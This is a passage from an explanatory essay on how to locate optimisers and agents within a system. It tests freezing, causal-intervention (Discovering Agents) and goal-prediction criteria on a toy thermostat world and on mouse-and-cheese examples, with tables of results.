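The test can mislead even when it works as intended. Changing some empty cells might create a glider that flies into the gun and destroys it, even though those cells were not part of the gun. Altair compares such cases to asteroids. Changing one cell at a time makes such collisions less likely, because it usually takes several cells to build something that flies.

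In the thermostat world, we can't find an optimiser by making a single change to the state, because the world recovers from every such change. The thermostat's rule is part of the dynamics and survives any change to T, H or C, whereas a machine in the Game of Life consists of cells, so changing cells can break it. We therefore have to interfere with the thermostat's rule, for instance by freezing a variable at its initial value.

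If we freeze H at +1 or −1, the room becomes as hot or as cold as possible, and if we freeze H at 0, it stays at its initial temperature. Only the start at T = 2 and H = 0 ends at the target temperature. Six other starts are at T = 2 at some point but don't stay there. If we freeze T instead, the heater ends at 0 only from the three starts with T = 2.

| Frozen part | Outcome tested | Starts that end there | Improbability of the normal outcome (bits) |
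|---|---|---|---|
| none | T = 2 or H = 0 | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| {H} | T = 2 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| {T} | H = 0 | 3 of 15 | 2.3 |
| {C} | T = 2 or H = 0 | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| {H, C} | T = 2 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |

The last column applies Yudkowsky's measure, with the frozen world as the default. The test correctly shows that the bystander bit contributes nothing. It can't exclude {H, C}, but we can do so by keeping only the smallest sets that pass.

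The more serious problem is that the room also passes the test. It reliably brings the heater's setting to 0, and it stops doing so when we hold its temperature fixed. By this test, the room optimises the heater's setting just as the heater optimises the room's temperature.

The scores depend on how we interfere with each part, so the heater's higher score isn't enough to identify it as the part responsible. If we give H a random value at every step instead of freezing it, the room is at 2 one fifth of the time. If we do the same to T, the heater is at 0 one fifth of the time, so both parts score 2.3 bits. If we instead freeze T at 2 for every start, the heater always ends at 0, and the room appears to contribute nothing.

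### Bottle caps and livers

Under many definitions, a system optimises for a goal if the goal would be achieved less well without the system, or with the system's parts scrambled. Daniel Filan's best-known counterexample is a bottle cap. Without the cap, the water would eventually leave the bottle, but we wouldn't normally say the cap optimises for keeping water in the bottle.

Flint replies that the capped bottle isn't an optimising system. The water only stays within a set of states it already occupied, and if we put one molecule outside, it doesn't return. A commenter on Altair's draft gives a related reason, which is that the cap stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. Both replies are convincing, and they imply that we should check whether the whole system is an optimising system before looking for the part responsible.

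That check does not rule out Filan's other counterexample, the liver. A person who works to make money can overcome many obstacles, so the person together with the economy is an optimising system. Without a working liver, the person would earn nothing, so the liver passes the freezing test as an optimiser of the person's bank balance.

Flint answers that we should stop asking whether the liver is an optimiser. The liver is necessary for the system's tendency, just as a fuel pump is necessary for a car to move, and in his view there is no further fact about whether optimisation happens there. This avoids the absurd conclusion that the liver is an optimiser, but leaves us without a general method for finding the part responsible.

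A less drastic reply is that the liver affects the bank balance only through the person's health, so health better describes what it promotes. But if we always prefer the nearest effect, every object optimises for whatever it immediately does, and the liver's target becomes the breakdown of particular chemicals. We would have to weigh directness against the complexity of the description. This reply doesn't help in the thermostat world, because the room acts on the heater directly.

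### Backups and shared work

A part can also be an optimiser without making any difference. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a kind of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. A competent player is trying to win a game of Go. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him and will take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing the player makes his side more likely to win, so comparing outcomes with and without him suggests that he is optimising to lose.

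Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case, at least if the opponent is weak enough. It classifies the whole arrangement correctly, since the game tends towards a win despite disturbances. But the arrangement includes the master, and the definition doesn't identify which of the two people is optimising.

A commenter replies that if the player wanted his side to win by any means, he failed to optimise by not letting the master play. The commenter thinks his behaviour better fits a different goal, such as winning by himself. Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so the commenter would require goals to be simple, as Kosoy's simplicity-weighted measure does. The commenter still sees a problem with mistaken agents. Suppose Alice presses a button because everyone has given her excellent evidence that it creates paintings, when in fact it destroys them. If we infer her goal from the results,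 we will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

The backup itself is easier to deal with. The master never intervened, so we can keep him in his seat and then remove the player. The side now loses, which shows that the player was responsible for its winning. Similarly, if a room has two identical thermostats, either of which can control the temperature alone, freezing one makes no difference unless we first hold the other's output at 0.

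This solution requires us to test combinations of parts. *Optimizer* raises the general problem that a system might keep optimising after any single part changes and stop only when several change together. Altair suggests that something like a binary search could locate an optimiser by repeatedly narrowing the region where changes matter. But if each half of the world contains a working backup, freezing either half doesn't stop the optimisation, so the result doesn't show which half to search next. Checking every combination avoids this problem but is practical only in small worlds.

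In some systems, there may be no small part responsible for the optimisation. Altair points out that if we destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, life would eventually fill it again. He concludes that evolution is an optimiser without a location. Flint says much the same about the tree. In such cases, it is reasonable for a test to return the whole system.

### Telling the heater from the room

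The thermostat world is small enough to try several ways of breaking the symmetry. One is Flint's retargetability test, which a system passes if a tiny change can give it a new target. The heater passes because we can change the target in its rule from 2 to 3, but we can also retarget the room. If an open window cools it by one unit per step, so that T′ = T + H − 1 within the usual limits, the heater always ends at +1 instead of 0. Each change alters one number in one rule. Flint means a physically small change, such as altering a few memory cells in a robot rather than a whole valley, but our equations contain no information about physical size.

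Duality gives a somewhat better result. Flint expects a system with a distinct engine to tolerate changes to the object but break easily under changes to the engine. We can test this by writing each rule as a table and changing one entry at a time. The heater's table has five rows, one for each new temperature, and ten possible changes. All ten prevent some starting states from settling at T = 2. The room's table has 15 rows and 60 possible changes, and ten of them have this effect. If we test for H = 0 instead, six of the heater's changes and ten of the room's cause failures. By this count the heater breaks more easily for either target, so it is the better candidate for the engine.

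The evidence is weak, though. Forty of the room's 60 changes affect combinations that can occur only at the start. Excluding those changes raises the room's share to 50%, close to the heater's 60% for H = 0. The marble in syrup has the same tables, so its velocity would also count as an engine.

A more ambitious test is success across many environments. A good controller should work in many different rooms, whereas a room might work only with a particular heater. We keep the heater's rule fixed and consider every possible room, meaning every table that gives the next temperature for each combination of T and H. The heater brings all 15 starts to T = 2 in exactly one room in 25. But the test doesn't separate this heater from one that switches off after the first step and stays off, which also succeeds in exactly one room in 25. The rates match because, after the first step, any rule that sets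 the heater from the temperature uses only five rows of the room's table, and every combination of entries in those rows is equally common across all possible rooms.

Success across environments is therefore informative only if we restrict the environments or give some of them more weight. In rooms where heating raises the temperature by one unit and cooling lowers it by one, the thermostat's rule works whenever there are three or more possible temperatures, and the switched-off heater never works. But the room does just as well on a similar test, because it still brings its heater to 0 if we replace that heater with one whose target is any temperature from 0 to 4.

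Kosoy's main objection to Flint suggests a stricter standard, in which agency requires learning as well as optimisation. An agent can steer any world in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Flint's definition doesn't require learning, so it also covers bacteria that spread an infection. Kosoy would add that an agent's preferences usually come in degrees, which a target set doesn't allow for.

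We can apply her standard by reversing the effect of the heater, so that heating cools the room and cooling warms it. The thermostat's rule now drives the temperature away from 2 from most starting points, and only three of 15 runs end there. A controller that monitored how the temperature responded and swapped its settings when necessary could succeed in both the normal room and the reversed one. Neither the heater nor the room can adapt to the reversal, so both fail the standard, as the marble does. That may be too strict for anyone who wants a thermostat to count as a simple case of goal-directedness. The heater can't learn, but its designer would have given it a different rule if heating had cooled the room.

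## Testing whether a part would act differently if its actions had other effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on facts like what the thermostat's designer would have done for a different room. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

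In this test, we change the effects of a part's actions and check whether the part acts differently. It differs from the freezing test, where we change the part itself and check whether the world still reaches its target.

### Variables and the rules behind them

In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Let D be the mouse's choice, X its new position and U whether it gets the cheese.

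In a causal graph, an arrow leads from one variable to another if setting the first to a different value changes the second while everything else is held fixed. The mouse's graph is D → X → U. Kenton and colleagues call these three the object-level variables and add a mechanism variable for each, which is the rule for how that variable responds to the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of X, written X̃, is the slipperiness of the ice. Ũ is the distribution of the cheese, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. A graph with both kinds of variable is called a mechanised causal graph.

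We can intervene on either kind. If we pick up the mouse in a single trial and put it on the left, we change X but not X̃, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. If we change the ice for every trial, we change X̃, and the mouse can learn about the change from experience. To measure its decision rule, we wait until it has finished learning and then watch what it does over many trials.

Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we move the cheese so that q = 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the move goes left. It also goes left if we leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that p = 0.25. Arrows therefore lead from both Ũ and X̃ to D̃, from the rules for later outcomes to the rule for an earlier action. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect each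 other. For example, the physical law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in every country. An agent violates this assumption, and the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* looks for such violations.

### From experiments to an agent

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, so these arrows alone don't show which one it cares about. The algorithm determines this in three steps.

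1. For every ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included, hold all the others fixed and vary the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another mechanism Ṽ, check whether it is terminal. It is terminal if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when the variables that W directly affects ignore W, and stops responding when the variables that V directly affects ignore V.
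3. For each terminal arrow from W̃ to Ṽ, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning an outcome that the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the second step gives these results:

| Arrow | Response continues when the first variable has no effects | Response stops when D has no effects | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
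| X̃ → D̃ | no | yes | no |
| Ũ → D̃ | yes | yes | yes |

We can cut X off from U by handing out cheese at random, wherever the mouse goes. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to something else. U has no direct effects in this graph, so there is nothing to cut. To cut D off from X, we put the mouse on a random side whatever it chooses, and then it has no reason to adapt to the cheese either. The algorithm labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves X as an ordinary chance variable. Each cut has to be a lasting change to a mechanism, because otherwise the mouse couldn't learn about it.

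Kenton estimates in the comments on a forum summary of the paper (*Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton, 2022) that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This estimate counts the pairs of variables. But to show that an arrow is absent, the algorithm as written also has to try every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Faster methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

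### What the correctness result assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the right decisions, utilities and agents if:

- each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, joined by paths from decisions to utilities, and no two agents share a utility
- after any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses the best response to the new situation
- an agent with several equally good rules always picks the first one in a fixed order
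- only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows
- the experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of the variables that affect it.

With weaker assumptions, the algorithm still finds decisions whose agents respond to the available interventions, but it may also label other variables as decisions.

The theorem assumes a game with perfectly rational players and shows that experiments identify them. It doesn't show that, in an arbitrary system, a variable the algorithm labels as a decision belongs to an agent, because the fourth assumption excludes any other source of terminal arrows. The second assumption is also demanding, since a real mouse might not notice a small change in the ice, and we would then miss an arrow.

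Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate the first assumption. In the first, a robot and the human it helps have the same utility, and the algorithm merges them into a single agent. In the second, a player's action affects only the other player's payoff, while her own payoff depends on what the other player does. She could influence her payoff through her decision rule, because the other player adapts to it, but the algorithm labels her action a chance variable.

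The labels also depend on which variables are in the graph. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if we leave out correctness instead, it becomes the utility. The number of agents can change too. In actor-critic learning, a common reinforcement learning design, an actor picks actions and a critic predicts how much reward they will bring. The full graph contains two agents, an actor that uses the critic's predictions to choose actions and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser graph of the same program contains a single agent that seeks reward. In the forum comments, Kenton expects that coarser variables won't change whether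 there is any agency, but he has no results to support this, and the paper warns that they might.

### Reversing the heater

The algorithm requires an object-level graph without loops, so we look at one step of the thermostat world, with temperature T, heater setting H = sign(2 − T) and next temperature T′ = T + H. If we reverse the heater's effect so that T′ = T − H, the heater's rule remains sign(2 − T) because it is a fixed part of the dynamics. No arrow therefore leads to the heater's mechanism, so the algorithm finds no decision.

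Because of this missing adaptation, only three of the 15 starts end at T = 2 in the reversed room. Those three, (1, −1), (2, 0) and (3, +1), happen to reach it on their first step.

The result changes if we count the designer as part of the system. A designer who knew that heating would cool this room would have used the rule sign(T − 2), which brings all 15 starts to T = 2 again. The heater's mechanism therefore responds to the mechanism of T′. It would stop responding if the heater were disconnected from the room, since the designer would have no reason to prefer one rule over the other. So the arrow between the two mechanisms is terminal, which makes H a decision and T′ its utility.

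Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, an AI policy that no longer changes after training usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They concede that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

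With the designer included, the test separates the heater from the room. If we change the heater's target from 2 to 3, nobody rebuilds the room to bring the heater back to 0, so the room's mechanism doesn't respond and T isn't a decision. The bystander bit isn't a decision either, and the algorithm doesn't attach the bit to the heater, because the algorithm labels each variable separately. The test also separates the thermostat from the marble in syrup, because nobody would redesign the tray if the marble's velocity carried it away from the hollow instead of towards it.

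But none of this follows from the equations of the thermostat world, which contain no designer. We would need a larger world that includes the factory, and would then have to decide how much earlier history to include. Evolution would have produced a different liver if our blood chemistry were different, so a liver together with its evolutionary history adapts too. That result is reasonable if we want to know what the liver is for, but it doesn't tell us whether the liver itself is an agent.

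### Which variables are mechanisms?

The researcher Ryan Carey makes a more basic objection in the comments on zac_kenton's summary. The definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come with that division. We would need to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubts that these questions have objective answers, and concludes that the paper does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

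Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agrees that the formalism relies on the division. On reflexes, he replies that humans would have different ones if they had evolved in a different world. He therefore attributes the decision behind a reflex to evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He would like to distinguish "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

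Whether the thermostat system contains an agent can depend on how we divide it into object-level variables and mechanisms, even when the equations stay the same. Suppose we give the heater a memory bit M, which is +1 or −1, and let H = M × sign(2 − T). M changes sign whenever the temperature was away from 2 and failed to move closer. From every starting state, this heater brings the temperature to 2 within four steps, whether heating warms the room or cools it. If we treat M as an object-level variable, the heater's rule is a fixed function of T and M, and M has a fixed rule of its own. Neither rule changes when we reverse the effect of heating on the room, so there is no agent. If we treat M as part of the heater's mechanism, the heater's rule changes from sign(2 − T) to −sign(2 − T) after a few runs in the reversed room, which is the adaptation that the definition requires.

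Everitt suggests that repetition can provide the division. In an appendix to the paper, a gambler repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on the choice and payout in the first. If we drop the first round's choice and payout from the graph, an arrow remains from the machines' payout rule to the second round's policy. Merging the two copies of each mechanism then gives a mechanised graph like the mouse's. This works when we know where one round ends and the next begins. In an unlabelled world, nobody resets the system between rounds, and we would have to find the rounds ourselves.

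*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, extends this approach by modelling a learning process step by step and deriving a mechanised graph for the period after learning has converged. Ånestrand acknowledges that it isn't always clear what to count as a mechanism, and that the choice can change the number of agents. In a system with two learners, treating one learner's rule as an object-level variable can make that learner part of the other's environment. Ånestrand concludes that finding every possible agent requires considering all 2ⁿ ways to divide n variables into mechanisms and object-level variables.

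Ånestrand also mentions the simpler option of counting a variable as a mechanism if it is constant or can converge to a specific value. In the thermostat world, T and H both converge, so they would be mechanisms and the bystander bit would be the only object-level variable.

Other researchers have responded by requiring or claiming less. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids mechanism variables and measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in an ordinary causal graph. In the abstract of a later version of *Discovering agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) claim only to discover "the presence of agents" and add the condition "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

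### What observation alone leaves open

Kenton and colleagues assume that we can run every experiment we need. They leave the case where we can only observe for future work. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) calls two processes observationally equivalent when no amount of passive data can distinguish them. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) studies an example with two correlated variables, either of which could be causing the other.

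The settled thermostat is an extreme case. Its record shows T = 2 and H = 0 forever, and T + H equals T − H when H is 0, so the record can't even show whether the heater warms or cools the room. A record of the room warming up would show that, but not whether the heater's rule would adapt if its effect on the room changed. An adaptive heater and a fixed one can behave identically as long as that effect stays the same.

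To learn about adaptation just by watching, we need the heater's effect to change without our intervention, for instance because an electrician swaps two wires. Even then, the electrician might have reprogrammed the thermostat on the same visit for an unrelated reason, so we couldn't tell whether the thermostat's new rule was a response to the new wiring.

### Finding out what an agent controls

If we already know which variables are an agent's actions, experiments can answer the narrower question of which other variables those actions control. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, study this question for reinforcement-learning programs whose observations include many irrelevant variables. They define the agent's causal sphere of influence as the set of observed variables whose later distribution changes when we set some action by hand.

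They show why correlation can't identify this set. Let a hidden variable C influence both the action and a distractor, which is a variable that the action doesn't affect:

- action = C + noise
- controlled variable one step later = action + noise
- distractor = C + noise

Suppose C is Gaussian with variance 1, and the noise terms are Gaussian with variances 0.1, 1 and 0.1, in that order. The action then shares 1.26 bits of information with the distractor and only 0.54 bits with the variable it controls. Anyone who ranks variables by mutual information will mistake the distractor for the controlled variable. If we choose the action at random, it no longer depends on C, so its correlation with the distractor disappears, but its effect on the controlled variable remains.

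The method, interventional boundary discovery, uses this fact by comparing 80 runs with an ordinary exploratory policy to 80 with uniformly random actions, each 200 steps long. For each observed variable, it computes the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and tests whether the two sets of runs differ significantly, correcting for the number of tests. The learning program then receives only the variables that showed a significant difference.

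Liu and colleagues tested interventional boundary discovery in 12 settings of simulated control tasks, with 6 to 100 distractors. They report that in 11 of the settings, programs using the method did as well as programs given exactly the right variables. In one task with six real variables and 50 distractors, the program scored 12 when it received all the variables, 929 when it used the method, and 925 when it received only the real variables. Selection by mutual information also scored 12, even though it was given the number of variables to choose. In a separate test, a hidden process influenced both the actions and 12 distractors. Mutual information wrongly selected 8.5 of the 12 on average, while the accuracy of interventional boundary discovery hardly changed.

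The method works only if we can override the actions and the causal structure stays the same during the test. It can also miss real influence. For example, if a variable becomes 1 exactly when a binary action differs from a hidden coin toss, the variable equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the action is, so its distribution never changes.

In the thermostat world, setting the heater H at random disturbs the temperature T but not the bystander bit C, so T is in the heater's sphere of influence and C isn't. Setting T at random also disturbs H, so H is in the room's sphere of influence. The method correctly finds both effects, but someone has to specify beforehand which variable is the action.

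## Testing whether a goal predicts what the part does

We have to change the effects of a part's actions to find out whether it would adapt, but we can ask what best explains its behaviour without changing anything. Daniel Dennett distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's construction. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict what such an agent would do. Dennett holds that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

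*Agents and Devices* discusses a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer, all examples from Dennett. Newton's laws predict a falling stone more easily than the goal of reaching the ground does, because that goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A mechanical description of a neural network that plays go is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

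This suggests testing whether assuming a goal predicts the part's behaviour better than assuming a mechanism. Researchers have made this test precise in several ways. The three described here start from a part with known inputs and outputs, so in an unlabelled world we would have to try them on each candidate part in turn.

### Goals against reflexes

*Agents and Devices* compares two explanations for a record of inputs x and outputs y. A device maps inputs directly to outputs. For an agent, we specify a goal and derive the outputs by working out how best to achieve it. We don't know which device or which goal to assume, so we average over many, using weights w that add up to 1 within each group:

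- M_d = Σ w_d P(y | x, device d)
- M_g = Σ w_u P(y | x, agent with goal u)

If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The agents may make mistakes. At each step an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and we average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose that exactly one of A actions is best at each of T steps and that the part takes it k times. The probability of the record, given the goal, is then

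1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, k) × (A − 1)^(T − k) ],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T.

The experiments use an object that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a particular balloon. A device reacts to its own last move and to what is in front of it, so there are 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible deterministic devices. The table gives the number of bits each explanation needs to encode the object's moves. Each bit an explanation saves doubles the odds in its favour.

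| Behaviour | Device (bits) | Agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| follows the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| heads for one balloon, then another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The object that took the detour still counts as an agent, although it used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The result for the object that changed course depends on whether agents may switch goals, as the table allows. Without switching, the agent explanation needs 132.9 bits, and the device explanation fits better. Neither explanation predicts random moves better than uniform guessing, which needs 2 bits per move, but the formula compares only these two explanations and gives the device a probability of 0.92.

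The four goals tested did not include avoiding walls, so the test could not have favoured that goal for the wall-follower, though it may seem plausible.

The set of devices matters just as much, and the thermostat is a borderline case only if the observer's set already includes short rules for thermostats. Suppose we record the heater's response to each of the five temperatures four times. If the goals are the five temperatures and the devices are look-up tables with a row for each temperature, the agent explanation is about 7,000 times as probable as the device explanation. If the devices are instead the five rules sign(k − T), with k from 0 to 4 and the same allowance for mistakes, both explanations predict almost the same outputs, and the probability of an agent is close to 1/2.

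### Goals as events

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that we know the part's entire policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives, and look for every goal consistent with that policy.

A teleo-environment describes a goal and a set of beliefs together. It is an imagined environment that receives the part's actions, returns sensor readings and may produce a success at each step. The part can't observe these successes. The part counts as optimal if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. We can then consistently treat it as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted a success. The real environment may be quite different, so a mouse searching an empty maze can be optimal for a maze with cheese in it.

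Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. For example, all policies do equally well in one where success never happens. It is more informative to require that the policy be the only optimal one, so that the goal determines the behaviour. The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic.

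One half of the proof uses the fact that a policy that randomises is a mixture of other policies. Its probability of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. For the other half, we construct an environment in which only the given behaviour guarantees success. For the heater, this environment sends every temperature with nonzero probability at every step. It produces a success with probability 1/2 per step as long as every setting so far has equalled sign(2 − T), and after any deviation it produces no more successes. The heater's rule therefore eventually succeeds with certainty, while every other policy has some chance of never succeeding.

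Another result describes how the attributed beliefs can change over time. If a policy is optimal for an environment, then after new inputs and actions the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but it also assumes that no success has happened yet, even if one has. Suppose that an agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.9 and enters room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where only action B brings a first one. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. It should choose B even though it is probably in X, because its choice makes a difference only in Y. (Whether anything inside the part works as such a belief is a separate question.)

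These results can fail when the part has limited memory. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem from decision theory. In a simple form, a driver must go straight on at the first junction and turn off at the second, but can't tell the junctions apart or remember having passed one. Always turning and never turning both fail. The best policy is to turn with probability 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So a random policy can be uniquely optimal among drivers without memory.

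### Scoring the predictions of a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how much better a goal predicts a part's decisions than uniform guessing does.

First we need to know what a goal predicts. A utility function U alone predicts only perfect behaviour, and we don't want to assume that the part is perfect. So for each level of expected utility the part could reach, we take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and a degree of competence. For a single decision d made after observing s, these policies have the form

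π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all options d′. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of the part's actual policy is the highest value, over all β, of

E[ log₂ π_β(d | s) + log₂ (number of options) ].

When there are several decisions, we add up their terms. In the paper's example, a mouse observes whether some cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β also gives a probability of 0.8, so the score is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit.

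Multiplying the utilities by a nonzero number or adding a constant doesn't change the score. The score is 0 if the part can't influence the utility. If we don't know the utility function, we choose some target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables gets. If a part can affect distant variables only through nearer ones, its score for the nearer ones is at least as high as for the distant ones, so we don't have to look far ahead for evidence of a goal.

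The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and a goal at its far end. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the walker one square further up than intended. The goal is worth 10 points, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. In the first experiment, as the policies' rate of random actions rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 nats to nearly 0, and the score for the best utility function that a small neural network could find fell from 26.1 nats to 0.09. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

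The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, since the policies were noisy versions of the best policy for the true reward. One likely reason is that the model assigns lower probability to costly mistakes than to harmless ones, whereas these policies made both equally often. The gap shows that the utility function that best predicts a policy need not be the one used to produce it.

The second experiment made the goal wider:

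| Goal length (squares) | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, as the paper predicts, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. However, it rises again at length 4. The other score stays high because the walker always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this better than the true reward does. At length 1, the search found a function that scored lower than the true reward, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best function.

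In the thermostat world, we consider one step after the uniform start, when all temperatures are equally likely. If utility is higher the closer the next temperature is to 2, the heater always picks the single best of its three settings and scores 1.58 bits, the maximum. The bystander bit scores 0 because it can't influence the temperature. We treat the room's next temperature as its decision and the heater's next setting as its target. The room turns the heater off in three cases out of five and scores 0.55 bits out of a possible 2.32.

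This separates the heater from the room, but we had to assume the room could choose any temperature. Once the room has settled, both parts reach their maximum scores. The marble in syrup again gets the same scores as the thermostat.

### A mouse with two moves

The three tests disagree about very simple behaviour. Suppose we watch a mouse for 20 trials, with the cheese on the left in ten and on the right in the other ten. The mouse sees the cheese and then goes left or right. *Agents and Devices* treats a device as a reaction to the side the cheese is on. The coin-tossing mouse in the table happens to go left half the time, whichever side the cheese is on.

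| Behaviour | P(agent), goal: cheese | P(agent), goals: cheese or left side | Uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment | Goal-directedness towards cheese (bits per trial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the cheese | 0.85 | 0.74 | yes | 1 |
| tosses a coin | 0.66 | 0.66 | no | 0 |
| always goes left | 0.00003 | 0.74 | yes | 0 |
| always avoids the cheese | 0.85 | 0.74 | yes | 1 |

The coin-tosser exposes a flaw in the Bayesian comparison. An agent with ε = 1/2 also acts by coin toss, so the agent and device explanations can both describe the coin-tosser's behaviour. The formula gives a higher probability to the agent explanation because it has only one adjustable number, while the device explanation has two, one for each side. With 1,000 evenly split trials, the probability that the coin-tosser is an agent rises to about 0.93. Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids this problem by comparing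 the goal with pure chance.

The mouse that always goes left is a device if cheese is the only possible goal. If we also allow being on the left as a goal, it is as much an agent as the mouse that seeks cheese. Its goal-directedness likewise rises from 0 to 1 bit if we measure it with respect to the mouse's position instead of whether the mouse gets the cheese.

A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. In the Bayesian comparison, this happens because ε is allowed to be close to 1. If we exclude values above 1/2, the mouse that avoids the cheese is classified as a device. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends the result, arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and suggests giving the score a negative sign if we want to tell the two mice apart. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, we would attribute a different goal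 to the mouse, such as staying away from cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that in a maze without cheese, no route is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the cheese. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suggest that the result for the black hole depends on how we formalise the case. But if all policies have the same expected utility, the maximum entropy model is uniform and every mouse scores 0. Their objection is stronger for the empty maze, where even a mouse that searches every corner scores 0.

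### Every behaviour maximises something

We can find a goal to fit any behaviour, even a rock rolling downhill. One way is to invent a utility function that assigns 1 to the observed behaviour and 0 to every other.

McGregor and colleagues accept this, and their heater's demanding environment is an invention of this kind. They describe their result as a sort of no-go theorem, since behaviour that is optimal for some task needn't have any recognisable features beyond being deterministic. They see this as a challenge for Bayesian tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. They also concede that their framework can't identify which of the permitted goals are natural or useful, and suspect that an answer will have to take limited cognitive resources into account.

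The Bayesian answer to invented goals is to give a goal less weight the longer its description is. A goal that spells out the whole behaviour then gets about the same weight as the corresponding device, so it has no advantage over the device. This works only if the agent and device explanations are distinct alternatives. Suppose we allow every computable device and give a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. A fixed program of c bits can turn any goal into the behaviour that achieves it, so every agent can also be described as a device using at most c more bits. The probability that the system is an agent can then never exceed 1/(1 + 2⁻ᶜ), however long we watch.

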